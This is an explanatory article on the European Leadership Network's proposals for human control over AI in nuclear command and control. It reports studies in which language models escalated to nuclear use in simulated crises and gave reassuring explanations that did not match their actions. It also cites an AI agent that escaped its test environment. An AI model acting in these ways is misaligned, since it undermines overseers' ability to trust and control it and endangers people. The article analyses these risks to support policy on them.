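# The European Leadership Network and human control over nuclear launch decisions

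## The European Leadership Network and what human control means

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a charity and a network of former, serving and rising European leaders who work on security problems. Authors who publish through it ask the nuclear-armed states, and five of them in particular, to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through military systems. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Alice Saltini (2023) asked the five to stop integrating high-risk AI models into the systems behind a nuclear launch. In *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, Nikita Gryazin (2026) asked them for a common agenda on human control, and asked all nuclear-armed states for fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The simplest proposal is for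 the five to pledge jointly that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The five are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P5. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty. The treaty's members meet every few years in a Review Conference, most recently in 2022 and 2026, and governments have used those meetings to make written promises about human control.

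### A network without positions

The European Leadership Network (ELN) says it has more than 450 past, present and future leaders and was founded in 2011. An article from that year, *The European Leadership Network* (2011), says it began in June 2010 as a partnership between a London defence think-tank and a cross-party group of British parliamentarians who favoured nuclear disarmament. Des Browne, UK Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008, convened the parliamentary group, co-founded the ELN and has chaired it since. RUSI's *Lord Des Browne* also lists him as vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and as an adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

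The organisation is small, with 15 employees and an income of £1.27 million in the year to February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's register entry, *European Leadership Network*. Its reach comes from its members. The largest group, the Senior Network, consists of political, military, diplomatic, business and civil society figures. They hold different political opinions but share a commitment to dialogue, according to the European Leadership Network's *Our Network Structure*. A separate network of younger leaders includes Russians and Americans.

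Most of the ELN's output consists of signed reports, shorter signed commentaries and statements by groups of named people. The reports usually draw on expert meetings. For the 2023 project, the ELN commissioned surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing on AI and nuclear weapons and discussed them at a workshop. It then brought experts from all five states to a second workshop, where they played through two crisis exercises. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation records that it later hosted a public event on the report with the ELN. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and New Technologies* describes an earlier project in which 20 former senior practitioners, including former NATO secretaries general and military chiefs, worked through a worst-case scenario. Afterward, they strongly wanted to keep a human in the loop. This is useful evidence of what experienced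 people want, but a workshop of 20 cannot show that their preference makes anyone safer.

None of this commits the ELN. Gryazin's commentary ends with the standard notice that the network "holds no formal policy positions" and that the opinions are the author's. Yet the ELN also lists "practical policy advocacy" among its methods, and its charitable objects include recommending measures that the trustees think likely to prevent conflict, subject to a duty to remain impartial. These are compatible because the institution picks the subject, raises the money, brings the experts together and publishes the result, while named people make the recommendations. The call for a moratorium, for example, is Saltini's rather than the ELN's. The institution is still not neutral, because its choice of subject already leans one way. Its *Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies* programme lists driving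 the adoption of risk reduction measures among its aims.

Outside funders paid for the main work on AI. The US State Department's arms control bureau supported the 2023 project. EU money paid for a follow-up brief, Saltini (2025), *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, which carries a notice that it does not reflect the EU's views. The ELN runs the 2026 Firebreaks project with two American partners. The project responds to a call from the Carnegie Corporation of New York for ways to reduce nuclear dangers from new technology, and the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page names Carnegie as the funder. The State Department grant came from one of the five governments that the report addresses. That government had already promised human control in 2022, so on that point the report's recommendation was largely for other governments to match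 its sponsor. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the moratorium that Saltini proposed would bind the United States as well.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state learns of an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. The United States has published more about its arrangements than the other four states have about theirs, so the American sequence is the usual example. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork of over 250 components that developed over decades. The system must ensure that the forces can always launch when the president orders it and never launch without that order or by accident, and these two demands conflict.

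Satellites with infrared sensors first detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Computers process the signals and send a warning to operations centres. The next step, attack assessment, is to establish how many missiles there are, where they came from, where they are heading and whether the attack is real. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American system uses "dual phenomenology" for this step, meaning two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor should not appear on radar.

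If the warning passes this check, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. They describe the possible attack, and the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, explains the options for a response. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president alone decides. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under half an hour, and detection, assessment and the conference all take up part of that time, so a president who wants the option of launching before the warheads land has only minutes to decide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* reports that some experts see the greatest danger in giving a single commander the option to launch on warning.

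Command centres on the ground then send the order to missile silos, submarines and bombers as a coded emergency action message. If an attack has destroyed those centres, aircraft send it instead. Crews confirm that the order is authentic, then launch.

Software already has a place in most of these steps. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, and Saltini's two papers for the ELN discuss where newer AI might join it. Set against the sequence, the uses look like this:

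| Step | Software already at work | Where newer AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Processing of satellite and radar signals | Spotting launch preparations in satellite images |
| Warning and attack assessment | Partly automated early warning | Combining data from many sensors, telling warheads from decoys, filtering out false alarms |
| Options for the leader | Planning of launch logistics and targets | Summarising the situation, comparing courses of action, re-ranking targets as news comes in |
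| The leader's decision | None | None directly; AI could shape what the leader reads |
| Transmission of the order | Communication networks | Finding working routes for messages under attack, defending networks |
| Launch | Missile guidance | More accurate delivery |

Most promises of human control address the leader's decision. But a president knows about an attack only what the earlier steps provide. Saltini's 2025 brief adds that AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3, for example through an intelligence platform that supplies NC3 with information, and many American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces.

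Governments keep secret how far they have already integrated newer AI into NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration has begun in the United States. They point to Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress, which called AI "central" to modernising NC3, and to partnerships between AI companies and the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The statement is decent evidence of intent. The partnerships are weaker evidence because the companies have disclosed only research and model testing, which are far removed from the operation of a warning centre.

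Other states have different systems. China's is simpler, with less Cold War hardware to replace. In India, a political council under the prime minister holds the authority that the American president holds alone. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that "NC3" in China refers mainly to software for command and control, whereas the American definition includes planning and decision-making.

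### Old automation and new AI

In the late 1950s, an American air-defence system called SAGE used one of the first computer networks to connect early-warning systems with the centres that controlled interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. In the 1960s, the United States had a rocket that could broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them. Saltini writes that both superpowers automated parts of early warning, of the logistics around launch orders, and of missile targeting and guidance. They automated warnings to give officials more time to think. Both governments then discovered how readily automated systems raised false alarms, and concluded that people had to check the data and make the final decision. They generally made an exception only for when an attack had left the decision-makers unable to act.

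The AI techniques of that period were rule-based. Engineers wrote down in advance what the machine should do with each kind of input, such as raising an alert if a heat source exceeded a certain brightness and moved in a certain way. Such a program works well when its rules cover the situation, but it can fail badly when something happens that no engineer foresaw. Even then, an engineer can find the rule afterwards and see what went wrong.

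In deep learning, engineers build a network of many layers of artificial neurons, which are simple calculating units, and train it on examples instead of writing rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network's outputs fit the examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can have billions or trillions of these adjustable numbers. These networks can handle far more varied tasks than rule-based programs, but they are much harder to inspect because there is no single rule for an engineer to find.

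Saltini firmly distinguishes the two because their risks differ. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades. It is therefore too late to keep AI out of nuclear systems altogether, and Saltini does not call for that. The 2025 brief identifies benefits in AI that has a narrow task, a backup and a human overseer. The dispute is about which kinds of AI to use, at which steps, and how much power to leave to the people involved.

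### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe that remaining power. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts without human involvement. The vocabulary comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition of "in the loop" from a 2012 US Department of Defense text on weapons that engage targets.

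In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. The same false signal would have different effects in three systems that can also launch missiles. With a human in the loop, nothing launches until someone with authority gives the order, so an officer who is unsure can wait. With a human on the loop, the system starts a countdown and launches at the end of it unless the officer stops it. The officer has to become confident enough to intervene before the time runs out, and hesitation or a broken communication line could let the launch go ahead. With the human out of the loop, the malfunction could start a war by itself.

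So the thing to ask about any arrangement is what happens if the person does nothing.

Petrov had no power to order a launch. He worked at the warning step, well before the leader's decision, and his judgement stopped the error there. A government could automate his job entirely, keep a human in the loop for the launch order, and still truthfully claim that a human decides. Su and colleagues find that states have not specified which actions along the chain must stay with humans, and that one government may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop while another takes it to mean a human on the loop.

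Gryazin proposes a minimum standard that does not depend on either phrase. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A leader whose approval the system requires, but who has ninety seconds and no way to find out how the machine arrived at its warning, is in the loop by the usual definition but would not meet this standard.

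## Why the network's authors think human control is at risk

A leader can keep the final say over a nuclear launch and still be unable to judge whether to order one. In a 2023 report, Saltini explains how AI could cause this through faults in the models, people's reliance on them, and competition between governments to adopt them.

### One phrase, five states

The 2023 project drew on the ELN's four literature surveys and on separate research in public documents about the United States. In the two tabletop exercises, analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from industry talked through a crisis as if the decisions were theirs. The premise was that one side believed its adversary had built AI into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or was using AI-enhanced tools.

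Saltini's central finding is that all five states accept the idea of a human in the loop, but it is unclear whether they mean the same thing by it. The evidence for the agreement is uneven. The American, British and French governments had publicly endorsed human control. Chinese official documents stressed the human role in using weapons but did not address AI in nuclear systems, so Saltini relied on an informal consensus among Chinese scholars, policy experts and some military officers. Russia's position was even less clear. Russian analysts generally agreed that people should be central to a nuclear decision, but some wanted AI throughout the command structure, and some saw a possible use for it in the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders.

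### What people did in the exercises

AI adds to the information that reaches a leader, and during the tabletop exercises many participants went back to traditional systems for early warning and data analysis. Confirmation bias also affected their trust in AI. Participants already inclined to escalate accepted aggressive advice more easily, while reluctant participants tended to disregard it. Younger participants in particular tended to trust the outputs, a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants wanted to understand the logic behind an output and to have separate warning systems that did not all draw on the same AI data.

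Two exercises with invited experts can suggest effects to look for, but they can't show how common those effects are. Saltini reports no counts and no comparison group that played the same crisis without AI. The difference between younger and older players could as easily be due to their professions as to their age. The players also knew that they were not facing a real missile attack.

The ELN's earlier exercise at least drew on 20 former senior nuclear practitioners, who met online in January 2021. Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey summarised the discussion in *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (2021). One of the report's examples is a modern Cuban missile crisis in which ten Khrushchevs appear on screen, contradicting one another, and the president has to work out which one is real. The report calls the human in the loop the "ultimate safety standard", but concedes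 that unaided people will never keep up with machines during, say, a cyberattack. It also raises the possibility that reserving the hardest decisions for people creates only an illusion of control, a worry that Saltini develops.

In the most recent and better-designed exercise, described in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) put groups through the same simulated crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI warnings that flagged where bias might enter a decision but made no recommendations. Participants again embraced AI when it supported their existing views and dismissed it when it did not. Some said that the model gave them confidence, while others objected that they did not know what it was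 optimising for. Since every group played the rounds in the same order, practice could explain any improvement by the third. The participants came from the UK, the EU, North America and Australia, so the workshop provides no evidence about Russian or Chinese officials. Still, selective trust has now appeared in two ELN exercises, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human checking, because people are least likely to catch a machine's error when it confirms what they already fear.

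### Four weaknesses in the models

The technical part of the case has become outdated faster than the rest. Saltini's 2025 brief names four limitations of deep-learning models: unreliability, opacity, vulnerability to cyber threats and misalignment.

Unreliable models can present false outputs as certain, a fault engineers call hallucination. In a warning centre, a model might mistake a natural phenomenon for a missile, or miss a real missile. Nuclear crises are also so rare that developers would have to train models on synthetic, or artificially generated, examples, which may not resemble a real attack.

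Saltini wrote in 2023 that leading models made errors at a significant rate, which is no longer a fair description of how the best models handle easy questions. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a success required being right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of the question. Some models of this generation miscount the coffee mugs in a picture, although models of the same generation have contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

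Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But it suits a warning centre better than an ordinary benchmark does, because the centre makes the same judgement day and night and one wrong answer could be disastrous. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than with text. This is only loosely relevant to satellite images, because the test used general-purpose models and everyday pictures. A specialised model trained on infrared data might do better or worse.

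Opacity is a separate problem because even a correct output may be impossible to check. People can trace only limited aspects of how a large model gets from an input to an output. According to Saltini's 2025 brief, some techniques make a model's reasoning more transparent but reduce its performance. An officer with a few minutes to confirm an attack therefore has no way to find out what triggered the alarm.

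Hostile states or other attackers could also mislead a leader about events by tampering with a model or its data, without tampering with the weapons themselves. Saltini describes no such attack on a nuclear system, and bases the argument on how the models work and on the incentive to attack them.

### Models in simulated crises

The fourth weakness, misalignment, is a mismatch between what a model does and what people want from it. Saltini's example is a simulation that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024, in which five AI models tended to escalate. One explained its move towards nuclear conflict with the words "I just want to have peace in the world". *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the models chose from 27 preset actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict, during a simulated 14-day crisis. All escalated at first, with no predictable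 pattern, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

Those models are now old, but two studies from 2026 tested newer ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing, in 95% of the games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. Deliberate all-out nuclear war happened once, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

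Time pressure seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A model that seems restrained in an unhurried test might behave differently during a real warning, which always has a deadline. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed. The games also ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to keep escalating.

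*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Payne's results were very different, even though some of the models were closely related. The rate of nuclear use seems to depend heavily on whether researchers give a model a single multiple-choice question or a long contest against an opponent. Neither study's results predict what a model would recommend inside a real command system.

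Neither study included human players, so they can't show that models are more dangerous than people. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

Their more useful result is that the models often answered inconsistently. They put every question to each model five times and shuffled the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this inconsistency comes from the test settings, which left some randomness in each answer. Removing the randomness would make the output look steadier, but it would also hide from the user that the model had been close to recommending something else. A consistent model is also not necessarily safe, since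 Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight on escalation and chose nuclear use most often.

Payne's games are also relevant to opacity, because current models write out reasons for their actions. Claude once wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of further escalation, then escalated dramatically on the same turn. GPT-5.2 described an expanded nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets". An officer could read such explanations in seconds and feel reassured without learning whether the advice was sound.

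### How a person in charge stops judging

These faults would matter less if people reliably caught them. Saltini expects both automation bias and its opposite, a "trust gap" in which people are too sceptical and ignore a machine that is right. Speed makes both worse. Saltini argues that operators could end up watching a system make decisions instead of making them themselves if it has more information than they do or works faster than they can follow.

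Suppose a model reports an incoming attack with high confidence, and the leader has eight minutes to decide. The leader can accept the report without effort but needs a reason to reject it, and nobody could find one in the model's workings and check it in time. An independent radar might provide one, which is why the wish for separate warning sources is the most practical result of the 2023 exercises. Without such a source, the leader's approval is still legally necessary but adds very little protection against a false alarm.

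Competition might lead governments to accept this risk. If one state seems to gain an advantage from AI, its rivals may feel they have to match the technology, counter it in some other way, or change their doctrine. A state that fears AI will help an enemy find and destroy its nuclear forces may adopt a policy of launching on warning, which would leave even less time for checking. Saltini found that all five states worry about an adversary integrating advanced AI first. That is not evidence that any of them has lowered its standards, and Saltini acknowledges that some experts think integration is moving more slowly in nuclear systems than elsewhere in the military because the algorithms are unpredictable.

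### The case that AI gives leaders more time

There is also a serious argument for using AI in nuclear decisions. AI can combine data from many sensors, assess a possible launch before anyone wakes the president, and watch for faults in the system itself, all without getting tired. Faster analysis could give the leader more time to decide, which is why both superpowers automated early warning during the Cold War. Better information could also calm a crisis by removing ambiguity. For some newer weapons, such as hypersonic vehicles, human processing alone may be too slow. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* adds that models can generate ideas without human bias or emotion, but notes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to imagine the opponent's position or slow things down so that tempers can cool.

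Saltini accepts the potential benefits but argues that AI can reduce ambiguity only if it is reliable and transparent, and that in 2023 it was neither. Fast analysis could also speed up the whole exchange, so that both sides act sooner and neither gains time to think. Results from Kelly and colleagues show that the reliability objection is now weaker. The rest of the argument holds up better. Whether AI gives a leader more time depends on how a government uses the minutes saved, which a better model cannot determine.

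The two sides also disagree less than it first appears, because Saltini does not object to narrow, supervised AI with a backup. In a 2025 brief, Saltini even sees a use for hallucinations in training, where they could confront officers with situations nobody had planned for. An AI that filters sensor data alongside an independent radar would give both sides much of what they want.

### Rating the risk

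Saltini proposed a two-part framework to separate acceptable uses from dangerous ones. The first part covers the technology: how transparent the model is, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how much it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability includes hallucination, cyber vulnerability and alignment. The second part covers integration, which depends on where in NC3 the model is used, with four levels of impact, and how much it does without supervision.

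| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring system health, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

Autonomy has three degrees. Light automation handles one task, a semi-autonomous system is partly automated but needs a person for crucial decisions, and a fully autonomous system decides and operates without human involvement.

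A large language model would carry the same technological risk whether it chose routes for messages across a damaged network or suggested courses of action to a president during a crisis, because it would be equally opaque and equally prone to hallucination in both roles. Saltini rates the impact of routing as low and that of suggesting courses of action as high. A bad route delays a message, but the system can detect the failure when no acknowledgement comes back and try another path, without anyone needing to understand why the model picked the first one. A bad course of action comes with no such signal. It may look reasonable, the president can't test it before acting, and Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that the same question might have produced different advice a moment later. Both systems could be semi-autonomous, with a person approving the important steps, so human involvement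 does not explain the difference in impact.

Some of the ratings are debatable. Sensor analysis is rated moderate, yet the Soviet false alarm of 1983 began with a satellite warning system. Identifying launch preparations is rated high, although it largely consists of analysing sensor data. Saltini also expected reliability risks to grow as models advanced, but Kelly and colleagues give reason to doubt this, at least for simple tasks. The gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and the model that did best on the stricter test had the smallest gap.

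The framework has no numerical scores. It doesn't specify how much weight to give opacity relative to area of use, or what total would make a system too dangerous. Saltini called it an initial concept and left the five states to develop a scoring system that would determine which models the proposed moratorium covers.

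## What the nuclear-weapon states are asked to do

In 2023, Saltini asked the P5 to keep the riskiest AI models out of the most sensitive parts of NC3 and to take a common position that humans stay in control when less risky models are used. Later requests have become more practical, because a promise of human control doesn't specify what the human will know or how much time there will be to decide.

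### The joint pledge

Saltini's report proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states (the P5) jointly pledge to keep a person in the loop for "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The pledge could build on the P5's January 2022 statement about avoiding war with one another. A companion paper published the same day, *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Saltini, 2023), suggested that the P5 pledge to preserve human involvement in "critical decision-making processes concerning nuclear weapons systems".

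The companion paper's wording is wider. Deciding whether a radar track is a real missile is arguably a critical decision about nuclear weapons, even though it is not a decision to launch. The narrower wording is easier to agree on, but it leaves out the warning step, where Petrov caught a false alarm in 1983.

Even in 2023, Saltini did not think a pledge would be enough. The companion paper also recommended that the P5 go beyond high-level principles, write joint guidelines for using AI safely in NC3, and invest in AI training for operators and decision-makers.

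One objection is that nobody could check whether a state was keeping the pledge. Saltini concedes in the 2025 brief that there is "no simple way to verify this", and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but whether a person must approve a launch depends on software and procedures inside secret command centres. An inspector with enough access to confirm human control might also learn how to disrupt the system.

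The objection is correct, but it weakens the narrow pledge less than the wide one. Leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they have little to gain from breaking a pledge to leave the final decision to humans. The main exception is that a state with vulnerable forces might want to automate retaliation in case an attack kills its leaders. States have more reason to cheat at the earlier steps, where automation saves time and outsiders would not see it.

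Another objection is that a human in the loop may not help much even if every state keeps its word. Russia Matters' summary of Saltini's report includes the remark that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The website prints the remark under Saltini's name and names no other speaker, but it does not come from the report's main text. The argument refers to 1983, when the Soviet system registered five incoming missiles, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) recounts. It holds that an operator is of no use in the loop if he cannot work out that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* makes a related point about leaders. It reports that senior policymakers were confident launch decisions would always rest with humans, but this confidence assumes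 that all humans judge well in a crisis and want to avoid war.

This shows that human control is not sufficient, but it can still help, as Petrov's judgement did. He could do better than the machine because he knew something about war that the satellite data did not contain, and because he could report a false alarm without first proving it. The objection is therefore a reason to ask the nuclear-weapon states for more than a pledge.

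### A moratorium on high-risk models

The moratorium would be a bigger commitment for governments. Saltini wanted the P5 to stop integrating the most advanced deep-learning models into the NC3 areas with the highest integration risks. This mainly meant large language models and other foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Based on the ratings in Saltini's risk framework, the areas would probably include suggesting courses of action in a crisis and identifying targets. The P5 could still use a language model to choose routes for messages. During the pause, they would assess the technology and discuss how to control and verify it.

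The moratorium's scope is unclear, because Saltini limits it to the highest-risk areas in one sentence and applies it to NC3 systems generally in another. It also focuses on foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, so it would not stop a government from installing a specialised vision model. Saltini warns that such a model could be very risky if it is opaque, prone to hallucination and used to analyse satellite images. The P5 would have to settle such cases in the scoring system that Saltini left to them.

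A bigger problem is that the moratorium would end only when the models become "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved. Saltini's own 2025 brief provides the best evidence that this may never happen, because it describes a trade-off between interpretability and performance. Governments would then have to choose between using a weaker model they could understand and waiting indefinitely for the stronger one.

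Saltini argued for a moratorium, but a moratorium is a ban if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. There may be a good case for permanently banning language models from recommending nuclear options to a president, especially when the same question can produce different advice a moment later. However, a government has more reason to refuse a pause if it suspects the pause is permanent. Full interpretability is also more than safety requires, because engineers do not have to trace every calculation inside a model to establish that it cannot cause a launch by itself.

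### Openness, shared testing and talks

Saltini asked the P5 to describe in national reports, for example to NPT meetings, how they plan to manage AI risks. Such explanations help when outsiders can't check whether a government is keeping a promise. Under the proposal, the treaty's members would also hold sessions with companies and academics.

Another proposal was "fear mapping", in which governments report what worries them about nuclear uses of AI. The UN's disarmament office or its disarmament research institute could design and collect the reports. This is probably the easiest of the useful proposals to carry out, because a state could say that it fears AI tracking of its submarines without revealing anything about its own AI. But a rival would learn where the state feels weak.

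Saltini also proposed shared red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The P5 would agree on standard methods and create a central laboratory to test their AI applications together. Common methods seem feasible, but the laboratory is hard to imagine for real warning software, because a state that brought its missile-detection model would show its rivals how to fool it. The laboratory might work for commercial models that several armed forces are considering adapting.

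Saltini gave priority to talks between the United States and China and between the United States and Russia. Official (track 1) talks would cover human control and the danger of relying too much on automation. Non-governmental (track 2) experts, advised by companies, would work on how to assure human oversight in practice and how to test whether a system is reliable. This division makes sense because experts can speak more freely than officials. But it gives the harder subject to people who have no authority over any nuclear system, so their work will have an effect only if governments adopt it.

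Daryl Kimball, director of the American non-profit Arms Control Association, told an assembly of Nobel laureates in July that the major nuclear-armed states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how each would put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

### What happens when the AI fails

By February 2025, the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a brief that month, Saltini wrote that such commitments "alone are insufficient" and proposed a different test, that "a failure of AI should never result in catastrophic consequences".

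A vision model that searches satellite images for missiles could start a crisis with one hallucination if it works alone and nobody checks its output. Although the model might be just as opaque, Saltini thinks it could be beneficial if engineers have greatly reduced its cyber and hallucination risks and a second system does the same job independently.

This threshold is better than full interpretability because a government can meet it by changing the system around the model. The government can also test, at least partly, whether the system meets the threshold by feeding in a false alarm and seeing how far it gets. The brief also includes a stricter version, in which no AI failure may lead to miscalculation or increase the risk of a catastrophe. Few complex warning systems could meet that version, with or without AI.

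The brief directed its recommendations to the European Union, which Saltini asked to do three things:

- Lead international discussion of AI and nuclear weapons. The EU could create a task force ahead of the next summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and bring in the P5 and eventually the other four nuclear-armed states.
- Put AI on the NPT's agenda by writing a working paper for the 2025 preparatory meeting and the 2026 Review Conference, and by organising events alongside them.
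- Pay for research into how AI in different parts of NC3 could lead to escalation. The nuclear-weapon states could later use the results to agree on risk thresholds.

France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and the EU has no say over how France controls them. The EU can host meetings and fund research, but others would have to act on the results. States have also struggled to reach agreement through the NPT. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that the 2026 Review Conference ended without consensus on an outcome document, and Kimball notes that this was the third failure in a row.

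### Fail-safe reviews

A state can examine its own safeguards without waiting for any of this. In February 2026, five organisations issued a joint statement, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon*: the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the ELN, the Grandview Institution in China and the Nuclear Threat Initiative in the United States. The ELN's name is in the heading, but the signatories are individuals. They include a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former head of Pakistan's army, two Chinese experts and Des Browne, who chairs the ELN. The only signatory with a Russian affiliation is an independent researcher listed under both Russia and Greece.

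The statement makes two cautiously worded requests. It calls on all countries with nuclear weapons to strengthen their safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, and says this process "could include" internal fail-safe reviews. It also says the P5 "should consider" endorsing nuclear fail-safe in a joint statement tied to the Review Conference that began in April 2026.

The signatories name AI as one danger, along with cyberattacks, political tension and the erosion of arms control, but they do not ask the P5 to pledge jointly that humans will make every decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could endorse fail-safe reviews and say nothing about AI. The soft wording makes the statement easier to accept, but it also lets governments accept it without doing much.

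Fail-safe reviews have one big advantage over a pledge. The signatories point out that stronger national safeguards would work without "any negotiation, treaty, or verification". A state that finds a fault in its own warning system makes both itself and its rivals safer, whatever the rivals do. The rivals could not know how thorough the review was, but they would not need to trust it to benefit.

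How much a review finds depends partly on who carries it out. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, Isabelle Williams describes the reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic, while the February statement calls them internal. These descriptions are compatible if the reviewers work for the state but outside the organisations that buy and operate the systems. Williams also argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A review that checks only whether each component meets its specification could miss a model that does so but still misleads people.

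In a July 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Gryazin adds that reviewers should ask whether someone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether it is still clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt or override an automated process. He also says states should repeat the reviews as the technology changes. He cites a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. The breach shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command.

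### Knowledge, challenge and time

Gryazin's minimum standard is that leaders can recognise, challenge and disregard an AI assessment. This turns a general promise into conditions that a government could build into its procedures.

A president may not know that a conclusion came from AI, even if software labelled the original assessment. The label can be lost when an analyst summarises the assessment and a senior officer summarises the analyst's version, so someone has to be responsible for passing it on. To challenge an assessment, a leader needs another source of evidence, such as an independent radar, or an adviser who understands the model's weaknesses. A government can grant the authority to disregard a machine in a written order, but the order won't provide more time to decide.

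Most of Gryazin's practical measures are ways to gain time, and most are decades old. De-alerting makes weapons take longer to prepare for launch, which reduces the pressure to act on a warning. Hotlines let leaders ask one another what is happening. Regular military contacts and advance notice of exercises make it less likely that one side mistakes routine activity for an attack. Gryazin wants states to test their hotlines regularly, add AI incidents and cyber disruption to their crisis procedures, and reconsider which exercises they announce now that some involve autonomous systems.

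De-alerting is the hardest of these measures to persuade states to accept. A state that fears a surprise attack on its missiles keeps them ready to launch for that reason, and it could become more reluctant to take them off alert if AI makes its forces easier to track. Hotlines and notifications require much smaller concessions.

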